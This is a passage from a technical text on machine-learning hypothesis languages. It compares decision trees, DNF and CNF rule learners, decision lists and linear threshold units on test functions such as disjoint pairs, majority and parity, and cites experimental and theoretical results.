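The table gives the smallest trees for 20 attributes, and the conjunction includes all 20. The last column comes from the code-length bound with ε = δ = 0.05. The code uses one bit per node to mark it as a test or a leaf, five bits to name the attribute at each test, and one bit for the label at each leaf.

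| Function, n = 20 | Positive leaves | Negative leaves | All leaves | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 1 | 20 | 21 | 2,300 |
| Disjoint pairs | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 227,000 |
| Majority | 184,756 | 167,960 | 352,716 | 39 million |
| Parity | 524,288 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 116 million |

The figures for majority and parity are far above the 1,048,576 possible cases, so the bound is useless for them. In languages made for these functions, 338 examples were enough for either.

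### The replication problem

The disjoint-pairs function has a large tree because the tree has to contain many copies of the same tests. A smaller function of the same kind, x1x2 OR x3x4x5, shows how this happens. Its smallest tree has eight tests and nine leaves:

```
x1?
├─ 0: x3?
│     ├─ 0: label 0
│     └─ 1: x4?
│           ├─ 0: label 0
│           └─ 1: x5?
│                 ├─ 0: label 0
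│                 └─ 1: label 1
└─ 1: x2?
      ├─ 1: label 1
      └─ 0: x3?
            ├─ 0: label 0
            └─ 1: x4?
                  ├─ 0: label 0
                  └─ 1: x5?
                        ├─ 0: label 0
                        └─ 1: label 1
```

The term x1x2 can fail in two ways, because x1 is 0 or because x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Either way, the label then depends on x3x4x5, but the two branches never rejoin, so each needs its own copy of the tests for that term. Machine-learning researchers call this the replication problem. Testing x3x4x5 first would be worse, because it can fail in three ways and the tree would need three copies of the tests for x1x2.

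The tree has six negative leaves, which is the product of the term lengths, 2 × 3. A general theorem says that if no attribute occurs more than once in a DNF formula, then every tree for the function has at least as many leaves as the product of the lengths of its terms. The proof has three steps:

1. A path to a negative leaf must include, for every term, a test that makes the term false. Otherwise some case on that path would make the term true, and its label would be 1.
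2. Consider the cases in which exactly one literal in each term is false. In the example, one of x1 and x2 is 0, and one of x3, x4 and x5 is 0. There are 2 × 3 = 6 such cases, and in general their number is the product of the term lengths.
3. The path for such a case has to test the one false literal in every term. Two different cases of this kind have a different false literal in at least one term, so they can't share a leaf.

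For ten disjoint pairs the product is 2^10, so the ten-term formula needs a tree with at least 1,024 leaves. This bound assumes that each test checks a single attribute. If a tree could test x3x4x5 as one attribute, three tests would be enough for the example above. The FRINGE algorithm builds such attributes during learning.

Replication also divides the training data. Suppose a learner has 2,600 examples of the ten-pair function, about the number the code-length bound gives for a DNF learner, and all cases are equally likely. After the tree has tested five pairs, the label is still undecided in 32 branches. About 24% of the examples, or 617, reach these branches, an average of 19 per branch. The least likely branch gets two or three.

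The tree then has to learn the same five remaining pairs separately in each branch. With 19 examples, an irrelevant attribute can easily have the highest gain by chance, and splitting on it divides the examples again without bringing the tree closer to the target function. A DNF learner can use all 2,600 examples to find the term x19x20.

A tree that is approximately right can be much smaller than an exact one. If all cases are equally likely, the ten-pair function equals 1 in 94.4% of them, so a single leaf labeled 1 has an error of 5.6%. The theorem is about exact representation, and how much replication matters in practice depends on how often the cases that need the extra leaves occur.

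### When greedy growth misses a small tree

A better search than the greedy one would not find smaller trees for these functions. According to *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020), Fiat and Pechyony proved in 2004 that greedy growth produces a tree of the smallest possible size for linear threshold functions and for DNF formulas without repeated attributes. This covers conjunctions, majority and disjoint pairs, provided that the program can calculate the gains from all possible cases. For the parity of all n attributes, every order of tests gives the same full tree.

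The search fails on some functions that have very small trees. The simplest is XOR, the parity of two attributes, when the examples also contain other attributes that don't matter. A tree with four leaves can represent it by testing x1 and then, on both branches, x2. But if all cases are equally likely, the entropy of the label is 1 bit both before and after any first split, so every attribute has a gain of zero.

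A greedy learner therefore picks its first split by chance. If it picks x1, then x2 has a gain of 1 bit on both branches and the tree is soon complete. If it picks an irrelevant attribute, the same problem recurs in each half of the data. Blanc and colleagues point out that, with any impurity formula, the learner may build a tree with a number of leaves proportional to 2^n before it does better than guessing. A program that stops when no split has a positive gain would do no better, because it would stop at the root.

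Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that the number of examples greedy trees need to learn XOR grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while for a learner that finds the best-fitting tree it grows only logarithmically. Their lower bound also applies to random forests, which combine many greedy trees.

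With 1,000 attributes and 1,000 examples, a path in the tree can have about ten tests before it runs out of examples. If the tests are effectively random, the chance that a path includes x1 or x2 is about 2%. A learner that checked all 499,500 pairs of attributes could identify the right pair from 24 examples with 95% probability, by the same argument as for parity functions in general.

Tan and colleagues also describe which functions greedy growth can learn. If attributes have the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, every function is a weighted sum of products of attributes. Greedy growth needs exponentially many examples unless the products can be ordered so that each contains at most one attribute that has not appeared before. The function x1 + x2 + x1x2x3 meets this condition, because x3 is the only new attribute in the last product. XOR fails it, because its only product, x1x2, introduces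 two new attributes at once. For functions that meet the condition, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attributes, except for special choices of the weights.

A function that only narrowly meets the condition can still need many examples to learn. If x1 has a small weight α in the sum αx1 + x2 + x1x2x3, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α², up to an exponential limit.

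These results assume that the attributes are independent and equally often 0 and 1, which Tan and colleagues admit is unlikely to describe any real data. Other distributions can make XOR easier to learn. For example, if x1 is 1 in 70% of cases, splitting on x2 has a gain of 0.12 bits, and a greedy learner with enough examples will choose that split.

Esmeir and Markovitch tested how much a better search can achieve with the same language. Their program estimates the value of each possible split by growing several partly random trees below it, and chooses the split that leads to the smallest total size. They compared it with other tree learners on the parity of five attributes, with five irrelevant attributes and 200 examples:

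| Method | Accuracy on new cases | Average number of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ID3 | 54.4% | 91.7 |
| C4.5 | 53.4% | 22.6 |
| ID3 looking two levels ahead | 56.8% | 78.5 |
| Sampling trees below each split | 99.9% | 32.2 |

The smallest correct tree for a parity of five attributes has 32 leaves. All four methods search over trees that test one attribute at a time, so the difference of 45 percentage points between ID3 and the sampling method comes from the search alone. Pruning did not help because it can only cut back the tree that greedy growth produced. Looking two levels ahead barely helped because no group of fewer than five of the attributes carries any information about the label.

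On more ordinary problems, a longer search makes less difference. Across 17 data sets, most of them standard benchmarks, the sampling method was significantly more accurate than ID3 on 13 and about equal on the other four, but many of the gains were below three percentage points. *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction* compares a very large number of trees and finds that greedy trees are as accurate as trees grown with limited lookahead, and that lookahead sometimes makes trees worse.

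### Do smaller trees predict better?

Quinlan argued in 1986 that if two trees fit the training examples, the simpler one is more likely to capture a real pattern and should classify more new cases correctly. The code-length bound gives this view some support, but it only limits the error of small trees and does not imply that the smallest tree that fits the data is the most accurate.

In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) tested the idea by constructing every tree that fits a training set. Their main target function was XYZ OR AB, which has the same form as x1x2 OR x3x4x5. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 of the 32 possible cases for training and used the other 12 for testing. Thousands of different trees fit a typical training set.

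Trees with five tests had a lower average error than trees with four, and trees with seven had a lower average error than trees with six. From seven to 16 tests, the average error rose with every added test.

These averages mix different training sets, and the sets that allow very small trees tend to be uninformative ones. Murphy and Pazzani therefore ran 1,000 more trials and grouped them by the size of the smallest tree that fit:

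| Tests in the smallest tree that fits | Trials out of 1,000 | Size most likely to be the most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 2 tests |
| 3 | 17 | 5 tests |
| 4 | 300 | 5 tests |
| 5 | 351 | 5 tests |
| 6 | 211 | 8 tests |
| 7 | 71 | 8 tests |
| 8 | 1 | 8 tests |

In 599 of the trials, the best choice was a tree one or two tests larger than the smallest. When the smallest tree had six tests, a random tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate 21% of the time. Even so, always choosing the smallest tree worked better than always choosing one larger by a fixed number of tests.

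Twenty examples may be too few for a target that needs eight tests. Murphy and Pazzani repeated the experiment with 31 of the 32 cases and again found that the smallest trees did worse than slightly larger ones. This adds little, because a tree with fewer than eight tests can't represent the target, so if it fits 31 cases it must be wrong on the last one. Their experiments with simpler targets are more informative. The smallest trees were the most accurate when the target was a single attribute or a conjunction of two. Murphy and Pazzani concluded that a learner with no knowledge of the target should still prefer simpler trees.

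Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, used real data and a different design. He wrote a program, C4.5X, that adds tests to a finished C4.5 tree without changing how it classifies any training example. It looks for parts of a leaf that contain no training examples and relabels them if nearby examples support another label. In his illustration, a leaf covers all cases with A ≤ 5 and is labeled "+" based on three positive examples, all with low values of B. Five examples outside the leaf have B > 5, and all are negative, so C4.5X would add a test on B and label the leaf's empty region "−".

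Webb split each of 13 data sets into training and test examples 100 times. The additions usually increased the number of nodes by about half, and the larger trees had higher average accuracy on 12 of the 13 data sets. The improvement was statistically significant on nine data sets with unpruned trees and on six with pruned trees. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points, and the single loss was 0.05 points.

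Webb's experiment shows that a larger tree can predict better than a smaller one that classifies the training data identically. As Webb notes, it doesn't show that size itself is useful, since C4.5X adds a test only where other examples support it. He also says his results are not an argument against pruning. On eight of the 13 data sets, adding tests to a pruned tree gave better results than adding them to an unpruned one.

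Defenders of simplicity replied in two ways. *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* (2001) argues that the number of nodes is the wrong measure of simplicity, and reports evidence for simplicity when it is measured by the length of a coded message. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch kept tree size as the measure but extended the test to many real problems. They sampled trees that fit the training data and found that smaller ones were likely to be more accurate, with a statistically significant correlation in most domains. This is the more direct reply to Murphy and Pazzani. Their main target function has a DNF formula with only two terms but needs a large tree, partly because of replication, so a preference for small trees suits it badly.

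Programs can now also find the most accurate tree of a given size on data sets with hundreds of thousands of examples. Van der Linden and colleagues used one to compare optimal and greedy trees on 109 real data sets. As long as the researchers tuned the size limit for each data set, the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average, and were less prone than greedy trees to fitting errors in the data. The last result contradicts the common worry that searching too thoroughly makes a tree fit such errors.

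Van der Linden and colleagues found that the gap between greedy and optimal trees grew with more data. Others had suggested that it would close, because Murthy and Salzberg found in 1995 that greedy trees become more accurate with more data. With a fixed depth limit, greedy growth did not find the best tree, no matter how many examples it had. Without a limit, greedy trees matched or exceeded the accuracy of optimal ones but were much larger.

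## Rules in disjunctive normal form

The smallest tree for x1x2 OR x3x4x5 has nine leaves because it tests x3x4x5 in two places. Written as if-then rules, the same function takes two lines:

- if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the label is 1
- if x3 = 1, x4 = 1 and x5 = 1, the label is 1

All other cases get the label 0. A rule set like this is a DNF formula with one term per rule. Two well-known programs that learn rules are AQ and CN2. Ryszard Michalski introduced AQ in 1969. Clark and Niblett designed CN2 for data that contain errors (*The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, 1989).

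### Learning one term at a time

Both programs use a method called covering. A term covers an example if it is true of that example. Quinlan's 1990 paper *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* summarizes the method in three steps:

1. Find a term that covers some positive examples (label 1) and no negative ones (label 0).
2. Add the term to the formula.
3. Remove the examples that it covers. If any positive examples remain, go back to step 1.

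Programs differ mainly in how they find the term. Mooney (1995), in *Encouraging Experimental Results on Learning CNF*, used a simple greedy program called PFOIL. It starts with an empty term, which covers everything, and adds one literal at a time until no negative example is left. Suppose the term so far covers P positive and N negative examples, and would cover p and n of them with one more literal. The gain from that literal is

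gain = p × (log2(p/(p + n)) − log2(P/(P + N)))

This favors literals that keep many positive examples and raise their share of the total. If the training data are all 32 cases of x1x2 OR x3x4x5, of which 11 are positive, PFOIL makes these choices:

| Term so far | Positive examples covered | Negative examples covered | Best literal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 11 | 21 | x1 (tied with x2) | 6.39 |
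| x1 | 9 | 7 | x2 | 6.64 |
| (empty) | 3 | 21 | x3 (tied with x4 and x5) | 3.00 |
| x3 | 3 | 9 | x4 (tied with x5) | 3.00 |
| x3x4 | 3 | 3 | x5 | 3.00 |

After the second choice, the term x1x2 covers eight positive examples and no negative ones. PFOIL removes those eight and starts a new term. The three remaining positive examples are 00111, 01111 and 10111, and it finds x3x4x5 from all three together. A tree that tests x1 and then x2 would send the first two down one branch and the last down another, so it would have to learn x3x4x5 in each.

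AQ builds a term from a single positive example, called the seed. It picks a negative example that the current term still covers and adds a literal that is true of the seed but false of that negative example. Clark and Niblett's version picks the negative examples closest to the seed first. If the seed is 11000, the closest negative examples are 10000 and 01000. The first differs from the seed only in x2 and the second only in x1, so the term has to be x1x2. When several literals would work, AQ keeps a limited number of alternative terms and extends them in parallel, which is called beam search.

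CN2 also uses beam search but has no seed. It tries every literal that could extend a term, and ranks terms higher when the examples they cover have low entropy. It can accept a term that covers a few examples of the wrong class if a statistical test indicates the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Clark and Niblett note that when CN2 keeps only one candidate at a time, it behaves like ID3 growing a single branch.

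Greedy covering has the same trouble with XOR as greedy trees, since no single literal has any gain. AQ can avoid this if the training data include the seed's closest neighbours, because only the neighbours that differ from it in x1 or x2 have a different label. With many attributes and few examples, those neighbours will usually be missing.

### How many terms the four test functions need

Every term in a DNF formula must be false wherever the function is 0, and this limits how many cases one term can cover.

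A conjunction is a single term.

For m disjoint pairs, m terms are enough, and no formula has fewer. There are m cases in which one pair is complete and all other attributes are 0. With two pairs, these are 1100 and 0011. They differ on all four attributes, so a term that covered both could not include any of them. It would then also cover 0000, where the function is 0. The same argument applies to any two of the m cases, so each needs its own term.

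For majority, the argument about leaves also applies to terms. With 20 attributes, a term that covers a case with exactly ten 1s must include all ten attributes that are 1, so each of the 184,756 such cases needs its own term.

For parity, every term must mention all n attributes, just as every path in a decision tree must test them all. Each term therefore covers only one case. Half of the 2^n cases are positive, so the rule needs 2^(n−1) terms.

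In CNF, one false clause makes the formula false, so every clause must be true wherever the function is 1. When exactly one attribute in each of the m disjoint pairs is 1, the label is 0, so some clause must be false. Changing any of the m zeros to 1 would complete a pair and make the label 1, so that clause must contain all m of those attributes. The clause is then true in every other such case, so the CNF needs a separate clause for each of the 2^m cases.

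The table gives the shortest formulas for 20 attributes, and the conjunction again includes all 20. The example counts come from the code-length bound with six bits per symbol and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Function, n = 20 | DNF terms | Sufficient examples, DNF | CNF clauses | Sufficient examples, CNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 1 | 1,900 | 20 | 3,500 |
| Disjoint pairs | 10 | 2,600 | 1,024 | 937,000 |
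| Majority | 184,756 | 169 million | 167,960 | 168 million |
| Parity | 524,288 | 916 million | 524,288 | 916 million |

DNF is the better language for disjoint pairs, and neither language is usable for majority or parity.

### Trees convert to rules, but rules may not convert to small trees

Since each positive leaf gives one term, a tree with s leaves converts to a DNF formula with at most s terms. The nine-leaf tree for x1x2 OR x3x4x5 has three positive leaves, which give

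x1x2 OR (x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3x4x5) OR (NOT x1 AND x3x4x5)

In DNF, the last two terms can merge into x3x4x5. A short DNF formula doesn't guarantee a comparably small decision tree. For example, if a formula has ten terms, each a pair of variables that appear in no other term, the smallest equivalent tree has 2,047 leaves.

A formula can take longer to write down than a tree even if it has fewer terms than the tree has leaves. Each term lists all its literals, while paths in a tree share the tests near the root. This is why the bounds for majority and parity are lower for trees, though they are useless in both languages.

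### Decision lists

A DNF learner writes rules only for the label 1 and assigns 0 to every input they don't cover, so swapping the labels can change the number of terms it needs. For the ten-pair function, the swap increases the shortest DNF from ten terms to 1,024.

Rivest's decision lists do not have this problem. A decision list is a sequence of rules, each with a term and a label, and the first rule whose term is true determines the label. The last rule has no condition. With the labels swapped, the ten-pair function becomes a list of 11 rules:

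if x1x2 then 0, else if x3x4 then 0, ..., else if x19x20 then 0, else 1

The order also allows exceptions to come before a general pattern. For the oatmeal, a list might first label every reeking bowl 0, then the remaining hot and bright bowls 1, and then everything else 0. CN2 produces lists of this kind. Clark and Niblett note the disadvantage that a reader can't understand a rule without considering all the rules before it.

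Rivest proved that decision lists whose terms have at most k literals can express every function that has a DNF or CNF formula with at most k literals per term or clause. They can also express every decision tree of depth k. Servedio reports Avrim Blum's result that any decision tree with s leaves can be rewritten as a decision list whose terms have at most log2(s) literals.

Rivest also claimed that some of these lists express functions that have neither kind of formula. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a mistake in his proof but confirmed the result. Rivest had assumed that a function has no DNF with at most k literals per term if some longer term implies the function but stops implying it when any literal is dropped. The function x1x2x3 OR (NOT x1 AND x4x5) is a counterexample for k = 3. The term x2x3x4x5 implies the function and needs all four of its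 literals to do so, but each term in the formula has only three.

Learning a list is simple if k is small. Rivest's program looks for any term whose covered examples all have the same label, adds it to the list with that label, removes those examples and repeats. A poor choice never leads to a dead end. If some list fits all the examples, the same list also fits whatever examples remain, so the program can always continue. With 20 attributes and k = 2, there are only 801 terms to try at each step. (Finding the shortest list is computationally hard, as it is for DNF.)

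The extra flexibility of decision lists increases the number of examples in the finite bound. A DNF formula with at most two literals per term is a selection from those 801 terms, which gives a bound of about 11,000 examples for ε = δ = 0.05. A decision list also gives each term a label and a position, and Rivest's count of the possible lists gives a bound of about 109,000.

### Mooney's comparison of DNF, CNF and trees

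The test functions show that DNF and CNF can differ enormously in length, but not which suits real problems better. When Mooney compared them, several popular programs learned DNF but none learned CNF, so he created one by reversing PFOIL. The new program adds clauses until every negative example makes at least one clause false, and builds each clause by adding literals until the clause is true of all positive examples.

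He tested both programs and ID3 on five data sets: soybean diseases, votes in the US Congress, hearing disorders and two collections of DNA sequences. None of the programs pruned its results, and he averaged over 25 random divisions into training and test data. The CNF program was never significantly less accurate than the other two, and it was more accurate on four of the five data sets. Its largest lead was about ten percentage points, on DNA sequences that contain boundaries between coding and non-coding regions. The programs differed little on the congressional votes.

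The CNF formulas were also usually shorter. Mooney gives three examples of formulas learned from the same data:

| Class | Literals in DNF | Literals in CNF |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary from a non-coding to a coding region | 26 | 17 |
| Normal hearing | 34 | 13 |
| Frog-eye leaf spot, a soybean disease | 33 | 28 |

Mooney attributes the difference to repetition. In the DNF for the DNA boundary, five of the seven terms begin with the same two literals. All seven terms for normal hearing include the condition that one hearing measurement is normal, which the CNF states once. He calls such classes "nearly conjunctive", meaning that a case must meet several requirements, some of which can be met in more than one way. DNF must repeat the common requirements in each term. CNF can also be repetitive. Its formula for leaf spot includes one literal in six clauses, but it was still shorter than the DNF.

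The comparison between DNF and CNF is a fair test of the languages, because the two programs are exact mirror images. The comparison with trees is less clear, because ID3 grew one tree for all the classes, while the other programs learned a separate formula for each class. On the hearing data, which have 24 classes, ID3 produced the simplest results.

Five data sets are too few to conclude that CNF is generally better. Negating a CNF formula gives a DNF formula of the same length, so learning a CNF for normal hearing is equivalent to learning if-then rules for all the other diagnoses. Mooney's result could therefore be restated as showing that, in these data, it was often easier to write rules for what falls outside a class than for the class itself. A DNF learner could get the same benefit by trying both.

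### Rules that cover few examples

A covering program adds terms until no positive examples are left, and the last ones may cover only one or two examples. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) pointed out that such terms are often wrong. A disjunct is one of the parts joined by OR, such as a term in a DNF formula or a leaf in a decision tree. Its size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly.

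Holte and his co-authors studied only two data sets. Weiss used 30 in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, running the tree learner C4.5 and the rule learner Ripper, both without pruning. On the congressional voting data, C4.5 produced 50 disjuncts, 45 of which had a size below ten. Disjuncts of size four or less accounted for 5.1% of the correct classifications of new cases and 73% of the errors. Since the overall error rate was 6.9%, these small disjuncts were wrong about half the time.

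The pattern varied a great deal between data sets. On ten of the 30, with both programs, the smallest disjuncts that together made 10% of the correct classifications also made more than half of the errors. Weiss measures the effect with a score that is 1 if the smallest disjuncts make all the errors and 0 if errors are spread evenly. The average was 0.47 for C4.5 and 0.45 for Ripper, but on some data sets the score was close to zero. The effect was strongest where the programs did well overall, so the claim that small disjuncts make most of the errors describes only the easier problems well.

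Chance explains part of this. With 20 attributes there are 496,128 possible terms of five literals. If 96 examples had random values and random labels, about 14,000 of these terms would cover exactly three examples, all of them positive. A program that searches this many terms will easily find rules that fit a few examples perfectly by chance.

Weiss suggests that a program's language can also make a problem hard to learn, if it can't express the problem's general patterns as large disjuncts. Among the test functions, majority and parity are clear examples. If all cases are equally likely, one term of disjoint pairs covers a quarter of them, whereas a term of majority with 20 attributes covers one in 1,024 and a term of parity covers a single case. A DNF learner for majority or parity will therefore produce only small disjuncts, however good its search is.

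Removing rules with little support often costs no accuracy. Clark and Niblett compared CN2, using its strictest statistical test, with their version of AQ, which tries to fit every training example. These are averages over five random divisions of three sets of medical records:

| Data set | AQ accuracy | AQ conditions | CN2 accuracy | CN2 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphography | 76% | 76 | 82% | 12 |
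| Breast cancer | 72% | 208 | 71% | 4 |
| Primary tumor | 35% | 562 | 36% | 19 |

On the breast cancer records, always predicting the more common outcome was right 71% of the time, so AQ had learned almost nothing with its 208 conditions. But small disjuncts can also describe real exceptions, and a program can't easily distinguish these from chance patterns. Weiss reports that attempts to make small disjuncts more accurate without making the rest less accurate have helped only marginally.

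### Short DNFs as readable classifiers

People often choose rules because they are easy to read. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a classifier interpretable if every decision has an explanation of at most k literals, meaning that those literals alone guarantee the label. In a DNF formula, any true term explains a positive decision, but an explanation of a negative decision must show that every term is false. For a formula with ten terms that share no variables, this takes ten literals, one from each term, even though each term has only two.

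Both labels can have short explanations only if the function and its negation both have DNF formulas with at most k literals per term. Decision trees of depth k meet this condition, because the path to a leaf explains the decision in at most k literals. Cooper and colleagues proved that any function that meets the condition needs at most k^k terms, or 27 for k = 3, however many attributes there are.

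They also propose a new family of such formulas, called nested k-DNFs. The program arranges literals in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each term takes some literals from the left end of one or more rows, with at most k literals in total. A false literal makes every term that includes it false, as well as any term that extends further along the same row, so one false literal in each row is always enough to explain a negative decision. With x1 and x2 in the first row and x3 and x4 in the second, the grid for k = 2 can express x1x2 OR x3x4, which needs a tree of depth four.

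Cooper and colleagues compared these formulas with CART trees of depth k on 11 data sets, some of them constructed. They learned one formula for the label 1 and another for the label 0. At k = 2, the better of the two formulas was more accurate than the tree on seven data sets, equally accurate on three and less accurate on one. At k = 6, it was more accurate on five, equally accurate on one and less accurate on five. These counts are somewhat biased toward DNF, because the better formula was chosen by its test results.

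The formulas were much smaller than the trees. At k = 6, the formula for the label 1 on a set of diabetes records had 5.8 terms on average and was right on 79.6% of new cases, while the tree had 43.4 leaves and was right on 77.4%. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because leaves cover both labels and terms cover only one. On tic-tac-toe boards, however, the tree was right on 92.3% and the better formula on only 79.4%. The label records whether the first player has won, which an ordinary DNF can express in eight terms, one for each winning line, so the poor result comes from the grid or from the simple search that fills it. Cooper and colleagues expect better search methods to help.

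Readability can also mean that a person can check how a classifier behaves as a whole. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, considered nine such tasks, including counting the cases that get the label 1 and checking whether an attribute ever matters. A program can do all nine efficiently for decision trees, but all nine are computationally hard for DNF formulas and decision lists in general. Counting, for example, is easy for a tree because each case reaches exactly one leaf, so we can add up the cases at the positive leaves. The terms of a DNF formula can overlap. With five attributes, x1x2 covers eight of the 32 cases and x3x4x5 covers four, but only 11 cases are positive because 11111 satisfies both terms. The number of possible overlaps grows exponentially with the number of terms. The nested formulas in the 2025 experiments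 had at most 15 terms on average, and at that size a computer can check every overlap.

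## Linear threshold units

With 20 attributes, a DNF formula for majority needs 184,756 terms. A weighted sum can express the same function in one line: add up the attributes and answer 1 if the total is at least ten. A linear threshold unit is the general form of this rule. It has a weight for each attribute, w1 to wn, and a threshold θ, and it gives a case the label 1 when

w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wnxn ≥ θ

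Otherwise the label is 0. An attribute with a negative weight counts against the label 1, and an attribute with a weight of zero has no effect.

With two attributes, the four possible cases are the corners of a square. The unit's boundary is a straight line, and every corner on one side is labeled 1. With three attributes, the cases are the corners of a cube and the boundary is a plane. In general, a unit can express a function only if a flat boundary separates the cases labeled 1 from the cases labeled 0. Such a boundary exists for 14 of the 16 functions of two attributes, 104 of the 256 functions of three, and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.

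### Which test functions a unit can express

A conjunction of k attributes needs weights of 1 and a threshold of k. Negated attributes get a weight of −1, so x1 AND NOT x3 becomes x1 − x3 ≥ 1. Majority also needs only weights of 1, with a threshold of n/2.

No unit can express disjoint pairs once there are two pairs. Suppose that one could express x1x2 OR x3x4:

1. Cases 1100 and 0011 have the label 1, so w1 + w2 ≥ θ and w3 + w4 ≥ θ. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 ≥ 2θ.
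2. Cases 1010 and 0101 have the label 0, so w1 + w3 < θ and w2 + w4 < θ. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 < 2θ.

The two results contradict each other, so the unit can't exist. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the same four cases occur when all the other attributes are 0.

A linear threshold unit cannot represent parity on two or more attributes. For two attributes, the unit must output 1 on inputs 10 and 01, so w1 ≥ θ and w2 ≥ θ. It must output 0 on 00 and 11, so θ > 0 and w1 + w2 < θ. But the first three inequalities give w1 + w2 ≥ 2θ > θ, which contradicts the fourth.

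The table compares how many examples suffice in three languages, with 20 attributes and ε = δ = 0.05. The code for the threshold unit uses two bits for each weight (−1, 0 or 1) and six bits for the threshold, 46 bits in all.

| Function, n = 20 | Decision tree | DNF | Threshold unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 2,300 | 1,900 | 700 |
| Disjoint pairs | 227,000 | 2,600 | cannot express it |
| Majority | 39 million | 169 million | 700 |
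| Parity | 116 million | 916 million | cannot express it |

Trees and DNF formulas have to list the ways half of the attributes can be 1, while a threshold unit only has to count the attributes that are 1. Even a learner that may choose any weights needs at most 4,774 examples by the finite bound. But threshold units have a restriction bias that trees and DNF formulas lack.

A unit can still approximate some functions outside its language. The unit 2x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 4 agrees with x1x2 OR x3x4 on 15 of the 16 cases, all but 0011. No unit approximates parity this well. With 20 attributes, the best unit agrees with parity on 59% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

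### How large the weights must be

Some threshold functions need much larger weights than majority does. Suppose 20 attributes are the digits of two ten-digit binary numbers, and the label is 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second. A unit can compare them by giving the digits of the first number the weights 512, 256, ..., 1 and those of the second −512, −256, ..., −1, with a threshold of 0. According to *On the size of weights for threshold gates* (Håstad, 1994), any unit for this function needs weights of essentially 2^(n/2), where n is the number of attributes.

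Decision lists can also lead to large weights. If every rule tests a single attribute, the list is a threshold function in which each weight is larger in magnitude than all the later weights combined. For example, "if x1 then 1, else if x2 then 0, else if x3 then 1, else 0" becomes 4x1 − 2x2 + x3 ≥ 1.

Håstad constructed a function that needs weights of about 2^((n log2 n)/2 − n), ignoring smaller factors. Its n = 2^m attributes have the values 1 and −1. The function treats its input as a table with a label for each setting of m other attributes. For each of the n parity functions of those m attributes, a sum measures how well the table agrees with it. The sums are in a fixed order, with parities of more attributes later, and the function outputs the sign of the last nonzero sum.

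Each sum therefore has to outweigh all the earlier ones. Håstad proves that the weight for a parity of k attributes must be about 2^(k−1) times the weight before it. The average value of k is m/2, so the n factors multiply to about 2^(nm/2 − n). No threshold function requires weights much larger than this. For 20 attributes with the values 1 and −1, whole-number weights of up to 73 million are enough for any threshold function.

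Large weights do not raise the bound of 4,774 examples, but they are a problem for algorithms that adjust the weights in small steps.

### Products as new attributes

A learner can overcome the limits of a threshold unit by adding new attributes. If it adds the product of every pair of attributes, the ten-pair function becomes a simple sum:

x1x2 + x3x4 + ... + x19x20 ≥ 1

XOR can be written as x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 ≥ 1. A threshold unit that includes products of attributes, as this one does, is a polynomial threshold function, and its degree d is the largest number of attributes in any product.

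The drawback is the number of weights, which grows roughly as n^d for n attributes and degree d. Degree 2 needs 210 weights with 20 attributes and about 500,000 with 1,000, while degree 3 needs 1,350 and about 167 million. With 20 attributes, the VC bound rises from 13,700 examples for a plain unit to 134,000 for degree 2. A DNF learner avoids this problem because it describes only the ten products that matter.

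For parity, even this method fails. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the late 1960s that the parity of n attributes needs a polynomial of degree n. Servedio notes that their proof reduces the problem to polynomials in a single variable:

1. Suppose that a polynomial p of degree d reaches θ exactly when an odd number of attributes are 1. Reordering the attributes does not change their parity, so the average of p over all possible orders has the same property.
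2. This average depends only on s, the number of attributes that are 1. For a product of k attributes, the average is the share of all groups of k attributes in which every attribute is 1. That share is s(s−1)...(s−k+1) divided by n(n−1)...(n−k+1), a polynomial in s of degree k. The average of p is therefore a polynomial q(s) of degree at most d.
3. The value of q is below θ at s = 0, at least θ at s = 1, below θ again at s = 2, and so on up to s = n. So q crosses a level just below θ at least n times. A polynomial of degree d can do this at most d times, so d is at least n.

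With 20 attributes, a learner that includes all products up to degree 20 has 1,048,575 products, one fewer than the number of possible cases. If the attributes had the values 1 and −1, parity would be a single product with one weight, but adding only that product would require knowing which one it is.

Some short DNF formulas also need a high degree. Minsky and Papert described one with about n^(1/3) terms that needs a degree proportional to n^(1/3). Servedio reports that a degree of about n^(1/3) log s is enough for any DNF formula with s terms. The weights can be even larger than for plain units. Podolskii (2013) proved in *Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions* that for some functions and some limits on the degree, the sum of the weights is doubly exponential in n.

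### Perceptron and Winnow

Two algorithms can both output threshold units and still need very different numbers of examples. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, introduced an alternative called Winnow. Both receive one example at a time, predict its label and then see the correct one. They change their weights only after a mistake, and only for attributes that are 1 in that example:

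- The perceptron starts with all weights at 0. It adds 1 to the weights if the correct label was 1 and subtracts 1 if it was 0. It also moves its threshold by 1 in the opposite direction.
- Winnow starts with all weights at 1 and a fixed threshold, here n/2. It doubles the weights if the correct label was 1 and sets them to 0 if it was 0. (A second version divides them instead, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the data.)

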